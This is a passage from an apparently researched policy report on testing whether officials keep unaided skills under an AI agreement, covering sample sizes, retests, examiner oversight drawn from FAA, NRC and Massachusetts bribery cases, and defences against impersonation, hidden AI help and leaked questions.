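According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 for people who catch half the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same approximation gives about 0.27 for someone who catches 90%. An official whose true d′ is exactly 2.93 will score below 2.93 about half the time because of luck in the choice of cases, so a pass mark equal to the standard would fail about half of the people who only just meet it.

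Lowering the pass mark to about 2.48 reduces this false-fail rate to 5%, but an official who catches only 80% of forgeries, at the same false-alarm rate, now passes half the time. An official's catch rate has to fall to about 73% before they fail four times out of five. The parties can trade false fails against false passes by moving the mark, but they need more cases to reduce both. Extra clean cases help most when false alarms are rare. In Gan and Gan's example, using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16.

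At ten minutes per application, 200 cases would take an official more than 33 hours. Precise individual scores are practical for quick tasks such as reading scans. For slower tasks, examiners could give twenty officials ten cases each and pool the answers. The pooled score would describe the staff as a group, but it could hide a few people far below the standard.

Many tasks can't be scored by counting hits and false alarms. For exams with separate questions, the NRC's guidance describes a method in which experts estimate how likely a barely qualified person would be to answer each question correctly, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark. The NRC accepts a mark of 80% or higher without further justification. It rejects marks that depend on how other candidates did, because the best members of an incompetent group would pass. The NRC acknowledges that the experts tend to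 disagree. Experts from rival states would also be tempted to favour a mark that their own officials can reach, so they should agree on the mark before either side has seen any results.

### How many people to draw

US rules on random drug testing show how to draw names from a roster. The eCFR's *Drug tests required*, which covers pipeline workers, gives every worker an equal chance of being picked in every draw, including anyone tested last month. The tests are unannounced and spread over the year. Employers must normally test at a rate of 50% of the workforce a year, but the regulator may lower the rate to 25% if fewer than 1% of tests across the industry are positive for two years running. A single year at 1% or above restores the 50% rate. An agreement on AI could likewise lower its testing rate after good results.

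A similar rule for railroads, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids any selection method that would let the employer target or protect particular people. The railroad must keep for at least two years the records needed to verify that a draw was random. A rival would want more than records, and could insist on supplying part of the random number used in the draw. None of these safeguards helps if someone falsifies the roster.

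The number of people to draw depends on how large a shortfall the inspector wants to detect. If 20% of a large roster is below standard and the test fails 80% of such people, each draw has a 16% chance of producing a true failure (0.20 × 0.80). The chance of at least one true failure in n draws is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. Seventeen draws give 94.8% and 18 give 95.7%, so an inspector who wants 95% confidence needs 18.

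Smaller shortfalls take many more draws to find. If half the roster is below standard, the inspector needs six draws, but if only 5% is, the inspector needs 74.

A firm whose entire roster is competent can also have failures among the 18 people drawn. If the test fails 5% of people who meet the standard, such a firm will have at least one failure about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). An agreement that treated any failure as a violation would wrongly put most honest firms in violation.

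Retesting everyone who fails is the cheapest remedy. If the second result is independent of the first, a competent person fails both tests only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Some people below standard will pass the retest, so the chance of catching one falls from 80% to 64%, and the chance that a draw yields a true failure is 12.8%. Twenty-two draws restore 95% confidence (1 − 0.872²² = 95.1%). A fully compliant firm would have a confirmed failure only about 5% of the time, and the inspector would usually have to give just one or two retests.

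The alternative is to tolerate a few failures. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes how vets do this when they use an imperfect test on some of the animals to decide whether a herd is diseased. They set a maximum number of positive results and treat the herd as healthy if the count does not exceed it. With the error rates used here, an inspector could test 50 people and accept up to five failures. A compliant firm would then exceed the limit about 4% of the time, and a firm with 20% of its roster below standard about 95% of the time. This approach requires testing more than twice as many people as the retest scheme, but it does not depend on the retest being independent.

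### When retests repeat the same mistake

Treating the retest as independent of the first test is a strong assumption. A competent official may fail because they freeze when someone watches them, or because the examiner has misread the standard, and either could recur at the retest. If competent people who fail once have a 50% chance of failing again, the false-fail rate after a retest is 2.5% instead of 0.25%, and a fully compliant firm would show at least one confirmed failure in 43% of inspections that test 22 people.

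A different examiner and new cases would remove some of these shared causes. NRC inspectors check that a reactor operator's retest is comparable in size to the original and contains no identical items. In simulator scenarios, every event has to change enough to require a different response from the operator.

A long delay before the retest creates the opposite problem, because an official who is below standard has time to practise. If practice reduces their chance of failing the second test from 80% to 60%, the inspector needs 30 draws instead of 22. Retests should probably follow within days, and the inspector should report both results, since a firm where many people fail and then pass may be coaching them between tests.

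### Small rosters

These calculations assume a roster so large that removing one name makes no difference. In a small group, testing a competent person raises the proportion of weak people among those left, so the inspector needs fewer draws. The exact calculation multiplies the probability of drawing each possible number of weak people by the chance that all of them pass by mistake. The table gives the smallest sample that has a 95% chance of producing a true failure when 20% of the roster is below standard.

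| People on the roster | Number below standard | Sample with one test | Sample with a retest of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 20% | 18 | 22 |
| 50 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | All 10 | All 10, for an 87% chance |
| 5 | 1 | All 5, for an 80% chance | All 5, for a 64% chance |

The reduction is modest, and in very small groups the inspector runs out of people to test. If one of five officials is below standard, even testing all five gives no better chance of finding that person than the test's own detection rate. Giving each person more cases would help, as would retesting the same people later in the year. If the inspector doesn't know how long the roster is, it is safest to assume it is very long, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* advises for surveys of animal disease.

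### Individuals or crews

If a crew makes decisions together, testing its members individually doesn't show how they communicate and divide the work. Testing only the crew can hide weak members, because one excellent member may make up for four weak ones and then retire. The NRC tests both individuals and crews. Each reactor operator performs at least five tasks individually and takes part in at least two simulator scenarios with a crew. Each scenario should include at least five malfunctions and two critical tasks. Inspectors calculate separate failure rates for individuals and for crews, and if either exceeds 20%, they record a deficiency in the operators' performance.

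Testing whole crews makes sampling harder. Fifty people in crews of five make only ten crews, and the table shows that the inspector has to test all ten.

Drawing whole crews and testing each member individually is more convenient, but people who train together tend to have the same strengths and gaps, so the fifth member adds less information than the first. Stevenson corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number tested from each group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With crews of five and a ρ of 0.2, D is 1.8, so the 22 draws become 40 people, or eight crews. Nobody knows ρ for visa officials, so the parties would have to estimate it from early rounds of testing.

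The inspector should test crews exactly as they appear on the duty list, because a crew the state assembles for the occasion could contain the best person from every shift.

### Pass/fail or graded results

A pass/fail result is easy to write into an agreement and reveals little to a rival about where a state is weak. But it leaves out most of what the test measured. If officials' average d′ fell from 3.6 to 3.1 over two years, nearly all of them would still pass, and a rival who saw only passes would not learn of the decline until it was almost too late.

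Graded scores can show such a trend if inspectors combine enough of them. In Gan and Gan's illustration, one test of 100 error cases and 100 clean ones can distinguish staff who detect half of all errors from staff who detect 90%, but it can't detect the skill lost in a single period. Detecting that loss would take more cases, longer intervals or results from several people. If inspectors average the scores, however, a state could offset a group of incompetent officials with a few brilliant ones.

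The best arrangement is probably to judge compliance on individual passes and fails, and to let the inspectors keep the scores. The inspectors could tell the other side whether the average score had fallen by more than an agreed amount, without revealing which tasks the officials found difficult.

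## Choosing examiners and checking their work

Pass marks and sample sizes are informative only if examiners grade honestly and consistently. If an examiner passes everybody, testing 18 people reveals no more than testing none. Rivals who rely on demonstrations therefore have to agree on who may be an examiner and how to detect wrong grades.

### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the examiner

Examiners have a reason to please whoever pays them or can end their work. The four common arrangements differ in who that is.

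| Examiner | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | The state | The regulator | The regulator | Staff shortages, bribery, and leniency when the state tests its own officials |
| Designated examiner | Usually the candidate | The regulator | The regulator, though candidates can also go elsewhere | Leniency to attract customers |
| The firm's own examiner | The firm | The firm | The firm | Pressure to pass colleagues whom the firm needs |
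| Peer from a rival firm | The rival or a shared fund | The rival or a joint body | Whoever made the appointment | Harsh grading of a competitor, or a deal to pass each other's staff |

In an agreement between states, a government inspector who tests the government's own visa officials is biased toward passing them, as a firm's own examiner is. An examiner from the other state has the opposite bias. The two could examine together, but they would need a rule for disagreements. If a candidate needs both votes, a hostile examiner can fail everyone, and if one vote is enough, a friendly examiner can pass everyone. It would be better to record the test and let a neutral third examiner settle split decisions.

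### How US designated pilot examiners work

Designated examiners, private individuals whom a regulator authorises to give official tests, conduct most US checkrides. *A Deeper Look at Part 141 Pilot School Examining Authority* (Mosey and Rosser, 2025) cites research that counted 851 of them in 2021 and attributed 87% of practical tests to them. Flight schools with permission to test their own students (examining authority) gave the other 13%. These shares total 100%, so they apparently leave out tests by the FAA's own inspectors.

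*Class Action Complaint* (Lasky and Puglia, 2026), a lawsuit by two former examiners, traces the system to 1940. According to the complaint, the regulator expanded it later that decade because budgets were tight and the industry was complaining about backlogs and corrupt government inspectors. Officials expected competition between examiners to keep fees down.

Government inspectors are still scarce. Until September 2023, FAA guidance advised its local offices to test at least half of a course's graduates themselves before giving a school examining authority. The offices did not have enough staff to do this, so they stopped considering applications. According to Mosey and Rosser, the FAA then dropped the advice.

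AVweb's *Report Shows Rise in DPE Supply* cites figures from a flight school association showing that 1,122 designated examiners gave 153,967 tests in the year to September 2025. Of those examiners, 264 gave 52.9% of the tests, while more than 28% of examiners averaged less than one test a week. AvBrief's *DPE Numbers Swell, More Tests Completed* reports that 22 examiners gave more than 500 tests each, or about two every working day. A careless examiner in that group could certify hundreds of unqualified pilots before anyone noticed.

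Candidates pay these examiners, and flight schools often influence which one they use. One student wrote to a magazine about a school that only let students use the examiner it chose. The FAA replied in Flying's *Don't Limit Your Training* that its rules are not designed for tailoring training to a preferred examiner's style, and that schools must train students to the full standard. The reply did not settle whether a school may insist on one examiner.

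A school may have an innocent reason for doing so. Mosey and Rosser surveyed chief flight instructors, and 22 of the 38 schools that answered the question had at most two examiners regularly available. Most of the schools also reported delays. Only 9.4% of the schools surveyed replied, and those with delays probably had more reason to.

But schools can also benefit from an easy examiner. To obtain examining authority, a school needs 90% of its students to pass at the first attempt for two years. Mosey and Rosser asked whether schools used or avoided particular examiners to improve this rate, but their paper does not report the answers. The FAA has also removed geographic limits on where examiners may work, as Flying's *FAA Commits to New DPE Policy to Provide More Pilot Examiners* describes. This relieves local shortages but also makes it easier to seek out a lenient examiner.

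### The 2021 reform proposals

In June 2021 a working group of an FAA advisory committee proposed changes to how the agency selects, trains and oversees examiners. The FAA (2022) accepted some of them, including a survey of candidates to supplement the interviews it already held with recently tested pilots. It also agreed to consider bringing back a knowledge test for examiner applicants, which it had dropped in 2008 on the advice of industry and FAA working groups.

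The FAA rejected a standard plan for conducting tests because examiners have to tailor each plan to the applicant. Tailoring makes a test harder to predict but makes different examiners' results harder to compare. Rivals would probably do better with a common plan and new cases for each test.

The FAA also turned down a limit of six testing events a day, under which the ground and flight portions would have counted separately. Examiners may already give three complete tests a day, with no limit on retests. The working group had wanted senior examiners to help choose new ones, but the FAA insisted that only government staff could do this. It supported the idea of a national oversight body but would not commit to one before studying the cost and feasibility.

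Since December 2020, examiners have been able to record a failure by ticking the codes for the tasks and elements the applicant failed. An analyst could use these codes to find, for example, an examiner who has given 500 tests and never failed anyone on emergency procedures.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires a nationwide oversight office for designated examiners, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Act also requires a survey system "to track the performance and merit of such examiners", as quoted in General Aviation News (2026).

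Ryan reports in *FAA Requests Input on New DPE Survey* that the FAA proposed a voluntary survey of about 12 yes-or-no questions on the examiner's professionalism, the testing environment, the content of the exam, and the length of its ground and flight portions. The agency expects 49,000 responses a year, about a third of the number of tests that designated examiners gave in fiscal 2025.

A candidate who paid for a pass will not report it, and one who got an easy test has little reason to complain. Survey questions about the length of the flight are more promising, because an honest candidate may mention a very short flight without realising it matters. An agreement on AI could use such a survey to decide which examiners to investigate, but the survey would not prove that the others are honest.

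### The lawsuit over dismissals

Lasky and Puglia filed their lawsuit in March 2026 on behalf of examiners whom the FAA had dismissed. They allege that the agency dismissed these examiners, all over 40, because of their age. They also allege that changes to FAA rules in 2021 and to its internal orders took away examiners' right to appeal and their access to the courts. However, the complaint quotes a 1950 law that let the government withdraw an examiner's authority at any time and for any reason it considered appropriate, which seems to favour the FAA.

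Whatever the courts decide, an agreement between rivals should not let either side dismiss examiners at will. Examiners whom a state can dismiss this way risk their jobs if they fail that state's officials on an exam. But if dismissal is too difficult, lenient examiners will stay in place for years. A reasonable compromise would be to appoint examiners for fixed terms and let a joint panel dismiss them for stated reasons. The panel could suspend an examiner while it investigated.

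### What happened to pilots with doubtful certificates

The FAA has several times stopped trusting an examiner's past results. In July 2020 it ordered new tests for pilots whom Michael Puehler of Cincinnati had tested between October 2008 and December 2019. The agency had reason to believe he had issued certificates to people who had not demonstrated the necessary qualifications. Several hundred pilots may have been affected, according to *Pilots who flew with discredited examiner face reexamination*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Puehler did not reply to the association's request for comment.

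He had worked under two of the four arrangements, first as an FAA employee and later as a designated examiner. In a statement quoted by Sclair (2020), the FAA said he might have improperly certified pilots in both roles. AOPA found an online profile in his name that also listed oversight of other designated examiners among his FAA duties. If the FAA's suspicion was right, moving from a government salary to candidates' fees made little difference to how he certified pilots.

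The FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Michael A. Puehler* (2020) describes how the retests worked. Each pilot received a letter and had 10 business days to arrange a test, normally to be held within 15 days of receiving the letter. An FAA inspector then gave the complete practical test for the highest certificate that Puehler had issued to that pilot, plus any ratings he had tested at that level. The FAA charged no fee, but pilots had to supply an aircraft and pay for any extra training. Pilots living abroad had to travel to the United States, although military and civilian personnel supporting US forces overseas could wait until they returned.

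Pilots who passed kept their certificates. Those who failed could surrender them or try again, flying with only a student's privileges in the meantime. Pilots who failed a second time and would not surrender their certificates faced revocation, and those who ignored the letter faced suspension.

The FAA exempted some pilots from retesting because they had since passed a harder test with a different examiner. For example, a private pilot whom Puehler had tested did not need a retest if another examiner had since passed them for a commercial certificate in the same kind of aircraft. An agreement on AI could adopt this rule, because a later pass from an independent examiner is good evidence and requires no extra testing.

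The main weakness of these retests was that the FAA ordered them nearly twelve years after the earliest of the doubtful tests. Plane & Pilot's opinion column *Going Direct* objects that such retests measure how well pilots remember test manoeuvres. Its writer had qualified on a jet since the original test but had never again practised the chandelle, a steep climbing turn. The objection is fair, since a failure after so long doesn't show that the first pass was wrong. But it doesn't excuse pilots who never met the standard, and the FAA had no other way to identify them.

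The FAA also recalled more than 300 pilots for retesting in 2013, after a public complaint about an examiner in the Northeast, according to AOPA's *FAA demands retest of pilots after discovering improper examinations*. The FAA's *Reexamination of Airmen Tested by Donald R. Lee* (2022) covered nearly four years of tests by an examiner in Anchorage, but only the tests for flying on instruments and for teaching instrument flying. Complaints are a poor way to discover lenient examiners, because the people best placed to complain are the pilots who benefited from the leniency.

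### False passes inside the Massachusetts State Police

Government employment does not prevent bribery either. Massachusetts State Police officers test people who want to drive large trucks and buses. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors charged six people in a 74-count indictment in January 2024. Four were state troopers, including Sergeant Gary Cederquist, who had led the testing unit.

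Cederquist was the only defendant to go to trial. In May 2025 a jury found him guilty on 48 counts, including conspiracy to commit extortion and falsification of records, and acquitted him on nine others. He had given false passing scores to 40 applicants, some of whom never took a test, according to Agency Checklists' *Ex-Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Guilty of Orchestrating False Commercial Driver’s License Tests* (2025). In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

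*Retired MSP sergeant gets jail time for commercial driver’s license scheme* (2025) describes bribes ranging from snacks and bottled water to a new driveway. Cederquist called one applicant "brain dead" but passed the person in exchange for a snowblower, according to FreightWaves' *Massachusetts man convicted in CDL bribery scam*.

The other defendants whose sentences federal prosecutors announced received much less:

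- Eric Mathison received a year and a day for conspiring to bribe Cederquist, according to *Boston Man Sentenced to Prison for Extortion Conspiracy*.
- Calvin Butner, a trooper, received three months for conspiring to falsify records, according to *Former Massachusetts State Trooper Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy*.
- Perry Mendes, also a trooper, received one month for the same offence, according to *Former State Trooper Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy*.
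- Scott Camara received one month for his role in passing four applicants who had not taken the test, and for lying to a grand jury.

Private examiners have committed the same fraud. FreightWaves' *CDL examiner pleads guilty to faking tests* reports that one in Mississippi took cash from several applicants and certified that they had passed a driving test he never gave them. In both states, the score sheet for a test that never took place could look just like a real one. The Massachusetts case is more worrying for an agreement on AI because the man who ran the unit was selling passes. Whoever supervises examiners should therefore not give tests, and people outside the unit should be able to check its results.

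### How the NRC checks plants that test their own operators

US nuclear plants use the third arrangement, in which the firm's own staff examine their colleagues. The NRC makes up for the conflict of interest by watching the examiners at work. Its inspection every two years proceeds as follows, under the NRC's procedure:

1. The plant sends its exams to the inspectors, preferably before they arrive. They review at least one complete written exam, ten individual tasks and four simulator scenarios, and count the flaws. A question with two correct answers is flawed, for example.
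2. The plant's evaluators run the operating test. The inspectors watch the simulator scenarios together and split up to watch individual tasks.
3. The inspectors judge for themselves whether each operator or crew they watch has passed, and compare their judgment with the plant's. They may discuss problems with the plant but may not interfere in the exam.
4. After the plant has graded everyone, an NRC examiner collects the results and calculates the failure rates. The examiner also compares the number of people tested with the number of licence holders, so that the plant can't quietly excuse its weakest operators.
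5. The NRC rates the significance of any finding by colour.

The colours run from Green, for the least serious findings, through White and Yellow to Red. The current decision chart is in the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019).

| Subject of the finding | Rating |
|---|---|
| Exam results | White if more than 40% of individuals or of crews failed, otherwise Green |
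| Quality of the written exam | White if more than 40% of the questions reviewed had flaws, otherwise Green |
| Quality of the operating test | White if more than 40% of the tasks or of the scenario events reviewed had flaws, otherwise Green |
| Conduct and grading of the operating test | Green |
| Retraining and retests | Green |
| Exam security | Green if no exam was affected, otherwise the NRC judges the case individually and considers enforcement |
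| Simulator | Green, unless its faults contributed to operator errors that significantly raised the risk in a real event |

An older NRC chart used a threshold of 75% of operators passing every part of the exam. It had a separate branch for grading errors that passed a candidate who should have failed, and it distinguished between crews and individuals. The NRC rewrote the chart in 2011, and the current version has neither the threshold nor that branch.

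Today, an inspector's disagreement with a plant's decision to pass someone counts as a possible deficiency in how the plant conducted the test. Any resulting finding is Green. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) explains that, in the agency's experience, such findings have not led to many operators being disqualified or to errors in the plant. The NRC used expert judgment to set the 20% threshold for recording a deficiency, and doubled it to get the 40% threshold for a White finding.

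This gives a plant an incentive to grade leniently. Suppose 45 of its 100 operators deserve to fail. Honest grading would result in a White finding. If the plant's evaluators wrongly pass six of the 45, the failure rate drops to 39% and the finding is Green. An inspector who notices one of the six will add a second finding, but that will also be Green. The NRC can treat deliberate violations more severely, but it would have to show that the leniency was deliberate.

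Inspectors may also miss occasional grading errors. If the plant's evaluators grade 5% of performances wrongly, inspectors who watch 20 performances have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The NRC's strongest safeguard is that it can give the exam itself if it loses confidence in the plant. It may do so after White findings on both the written exam and the operating test, after someone has actually compromised an exam, or in response to allegations. It may also watch more crews if one fails a scenario during the inspection.

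Rival states have no regulator above them to take over a test, so their agreement would have to say when someone else takes over. For example, if inspectors disagreed with more than one in ten of a state's grades, the other side could run the next round. The agreement should also treat a wrong pass at least as seriously as an honest fail, which the NRC's chart does not do.

The nuclear industry also has peer oversight, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC lets the institute pursue the deficiencies it finds, unless the NRC's legal duty to protect public safety requires it to step in. Plants may be franker with a body of their peers if an admission is less likely to lead to a penalty. Rival states would find this hard to copy, because a rival that learns of a weakness could exploit it.

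### Measuring examiner agreement

Even honest examiners may grade the same performance differently. The share of performances on which two examiners agree is a misleading measure of their consistency when most candidates pass. Suppose two examiners grade the same 100 recordings. They both pass 83 candidates, both fail three, and disagree about the other 14, so they agree 86% of the time. But each examiner fails ten candidates, and the other agrees with only three of those failures.

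Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two examiners each pass 90% of candidates and agree on 86% of results. If they graded at random at that pass rate, they would both pass a candidate 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These examiners agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

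Kappa also has a weakness, since it can be low simply because almost everyone in the sample is competent. The recordings should therefore include plenty of performances close to the pass mark, where examiners are most likely to differ. The parties should also check which examiner passed each disputed candidate. If one examiner passed all 14, that examiner is more lenient, and training might correct the difference. If each passed seven, they are probably looking for different things, and the standard may need rewriting.

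Two examiners can also agree and both be wrong. NRC inspectors expect to agree with every grade they see given, but their agreement is reassuring only if they apply the right standard. For tasks with known answers, such as spotting forged documents, examiners can check their grades against those answers as well as against each other's grades.

The same recordings can show whether examiner training works. Examiners from both sides would grade one set separately, discuss their differences, and then grade a new set. If agreement rises only on the recordings they discussed, the examiners have learned the answers to those cases but not how to apply the standard more consistently.

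### Checks that catch lenient or corrupt examiners

Random assignment is the easiest protection to set up. If a draw on the morning of the test assigns the examiners, a school can't steer students to a favourite, and a candidate doesn't know whom to bribe. The draw also spreads strong and weak candidates evenly among examiners, which makes their pass rates easier to compare. Someone who gives no tests should run the draw. In Massachusetts, a draw within the unit would have offered little protection if the unit's leader had been able to change the result.

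Double grading requires a recording of every test, so that a second examiner can grade a random sample without knowing the first result. If someone had rechecked a random tenth of the Massachusetts tests, the chance of missing all 40 of Cederquist's false passes would have been about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰), assuming that a recheck always exposes a false pass. Applicants who never took the test would have had no recording. The sample should include failures as well as passes. Otherwise examiners will learn that only leniency gets them into trouble, and will fail people to be safe.

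Pass rates can help identify examiners who pass many candidates they should fail. Suppose 80% of all candidates pass. If an honest examiner gives 137 tests a year, the US average for designated examiners, their yearly pass rate will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. A rate above 90%, about three standard deviations over the average, would justify an investigation. For an examiner with 500 tests, the same threshold is about 85%. For one with 40 tests it is 99%, so pass rates are almost useless for checking the many examiners who give few tests.

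An unusual pass rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct, since the examiner may work with an excellent school. With 1,122 examiners, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag about 26 honest examiners as lenient by chance alone. The method also won't catch an examiner who sells a few passes. Ten false passes in 500 tests raise the pass rate by at most two percentage points, which is barely more than one standard deviation.

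In a blind retest, a second examiner tests people who have recently passed, without knowing who examined them before or that this is a retest. Suppose 20% of candidates are below standard, and an honest test fails 80% of them and 5% of those who meet the standard. About 9% of the people passed by an honest examiner will fail the retest, compared with 20% if the first examiner passed everybody.

Telling those two examiners apart takes about 100 retests each. If 15 or more failures trigger an investigation, an honest examiner will face one about 3% of the time, and an examiner who passes everybody will face one about 92% of the time. Doing that many retests for every examiner is too expensive, so the parties should reserve blind retests for those whose recordings or pass rates look suspicious.

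## Preventing cheating by candidates and their employers

An examiner who is honest and grades accurately can still be deceived by candidates or their employers. A candidate may send a substitute, get answers from AI, or see the questions beforehand. An employer may arrange for the examiner to meet only its best people.

In most professions employers have some interest in catching cheats, because incompetent staff cost them money. But under an agreement on AI, a state whose officials had lost their skills would want them to pass as much as the officials themselves would. The parties therefore have to check whether every defence still works when the employer helps candidates cheat.

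### Sending someone else to take the test

In 2011 prosecutors on Long Island, New York, accused a college student of using false identity documents to take the SAT, a US university entrance exam, for at least six teenagers. Staff at the teenagers' school had heard rumours, so they looked for pupils whose scores were far above their grades and who had taken the test at a different school. The organisers of the SAT and its rival, the ACT, then began requiring a photograph at registration, which test-centre staff could compare with the person who arrived.

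This check depended on honest staff. In a fraud that federal prosecutors exposed in 2019, test administrators took bribes to let a Florida man, Mark Riddell, take exams for candidates or correct their answers. Investigators first heard of the wider scheme from a suspect in an unrelated financial case.

Identity documents are even weaker evidence when a state is being tested, because the state issues them. It could give its best officer a genuine passport in a weaker colleague's name. Inspectors could instead photograph and fingerprint everyone on the roster at the first visit, and compare candidates with those records later. If the state doesn't want a rival to hold its officers' fingerprints, the records could stay on site in a container that both sides have sealed. Comparing candidates with the records would prevent substitutions after the first visit, but it wouldn't show that the people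 enrolled that day do the job. To check that, inspectors could ask candidates about cases they handled that week and compare the answers with the files.

Signed attendance lists can be false, so someone has to check who is present. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that some guards at Oak Ridge, a group of US nuclear sites in Tennessee, had signed for refresher training they never received.

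### Hidden help from AI

Secret AI help is the most serious threat to a test of unaided competence because it can turn a clear failure into an excellent score. It already happens in professional exams. During an internal course on using AI, a partner at KPMG Australia uploaded a course manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a retest, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

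International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner* reports that the firm's own monitoring detected the upload the month after the partner completed the training. The other 27 cases involved managers or more junior staff, and KPMG voluntarily raised the matter with Australia's securities regulator. Such monitoring works only if the employer wants to catch cheating, because a firm that needed everyone to pass could switch it off. KPMG's monitoring would also probably have missed a manual photographed with a personal phone.

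The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body with over 250,000 members, introduced remotely supervised exams during the Covid-19 pandemic but has since largely abandoned them. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* states that all session-based exams take place in centres from March 2026, except in countries without a centre. The law firm Kingsley Napley mentions a further exception for medical needs in *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, concluded that safeguards for online exams could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those using AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. Inspectors who supervised a rival's officials by webcam would have the same problem, and the officials' employer might also be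 helping them cheat.

An exam room is safer, but glasses can now have a camera, a display and a connection to an AI model. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on a case in New Zealand and an expert's warning that banning the technology will not solve the problem. In November, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, also wrote to exam boards about wearable technology in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026). Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that the boards must train exam supervisors to deal with the technology before next summer's school exams.

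China has also tried restricting the AI itself. Ding's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025) reported that AI companies had disabled features during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. According to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), the chatbots affected included Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi. They restricted photo recognition during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, and some that could still read a photo refused to answer questions about it. The restrictions also inconvenienced university students who were not taking the gaokao.

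Companies announced similar measures for 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* cites a Chinese state television report that major platforms would stop solving photographed questions at set times. ByteDance confirmed that Doubao would stay available with some features restricted, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

A shutdown like this requires a fixed timetable and the cooperation of every major provider. It can't stop a model that runs on the candidate's own device. In an agreement between states, the inspected state may also control the provider, so inspectors would have to verify its assurance that the AI is off. They could partly do this by watching whether the ministry's automatic decisions stop too.

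### How chess polices unaided play

Chess organisers have dealt with this problem the longest. Chess engines have been far stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and they can run on a phone. Organisers of major tournaments scan players for electronic devices and ban phones from the playing area. Many also delay the live broadcast so that an accomplice can't follow the game and send back moves in time.

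The second defence is statistical. An analyst estimates how often a player of a given rating would choose the engine's preferred moves in the positions that arose, then calculates how many standard deviations the player's actual frequency is above that estimate. An honest performance exceeds three standard deviations by chance about once in 740 times, so screening 10,000 honest performances would produce 13 or 14 false alarms. A threshold of four standard deviations reduces the false alarm rate to about one in 31,600. Both rates hold only if the player's rating is accurate, and a fast-improving teenager may be much better than their rating implies.

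A high threshold also misses careful cheats. A grandmaster may need help with only one or two moves in a game, which barely affects the statistics. The statistics are therefore most useful for deciding whom to watch. The International Chess Federation's screening had drawn attention to Igors Rausis, a grandmaster whose rating had risen steeply in his fifties, before officials caught him using a phone in a toilet at a 2019 tournament in Strasbourg. He admitted cheating, and the federation banned him for six years.

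A dispute over cheating can remain unresolved without physical evidence. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online when he was 12 and 16, but denied cheating in person. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who developed the federation's statistical method, examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no evidence of cheating.

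Inspectors could adapt the statistical approach by planting cases that the state's AI is known to get wrong. Suppose they include ten forgeries that the AI always accepts and that a competent official working alone detects each 90% of the time. Such an official would miss five or more only about once in 600 tests, while someone copying the AI would miss all ten. An incompetent official might miss them too, but would also miss forgeries that the AI catches.

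This requires access to the AI, and the state could cheat with a different model. Honest officials who use the AI every day may also have picked up its blind spots. A suspicious result should therefore lead to a second test in a more secure room before anyone alleges a violation.

### Leaked questions

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly tests. Investigators had found test material on three officers' phones during a drug inquiry. The Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) describes a ring of four officers who sent answers by text and photograph, with signs of cheating as far back as November 2011. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missile officers, and a review found evidence against officers in 79 of 88 cases. Some of these officers had known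 about the cheating and not reported it.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who oversaw the missile force, said that none of the officers involved had needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but they felt pressure to score 100% because some commanders based promotions on test scores alone. Wilson may be right, but the compromised tests can't confirm it. The Air Force responded by recording only passes and fails and planning more evaluations of crews at work. A separate study of training and evaluation largely agreed with the investigation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). An agreement on AI should likewise keep individual scores from the candidates' superiors as well as from the rival.

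Reporters asked how the Air Force knew the cheating was confined to one base. Wilson replied that investigators had questioned crews at the other bases and that the evidence had not led there. He did not describe any search of phones at those bases. Since the cheating was first discovered through phones seized for another reason, asking people whether they had cheated was a weak check.

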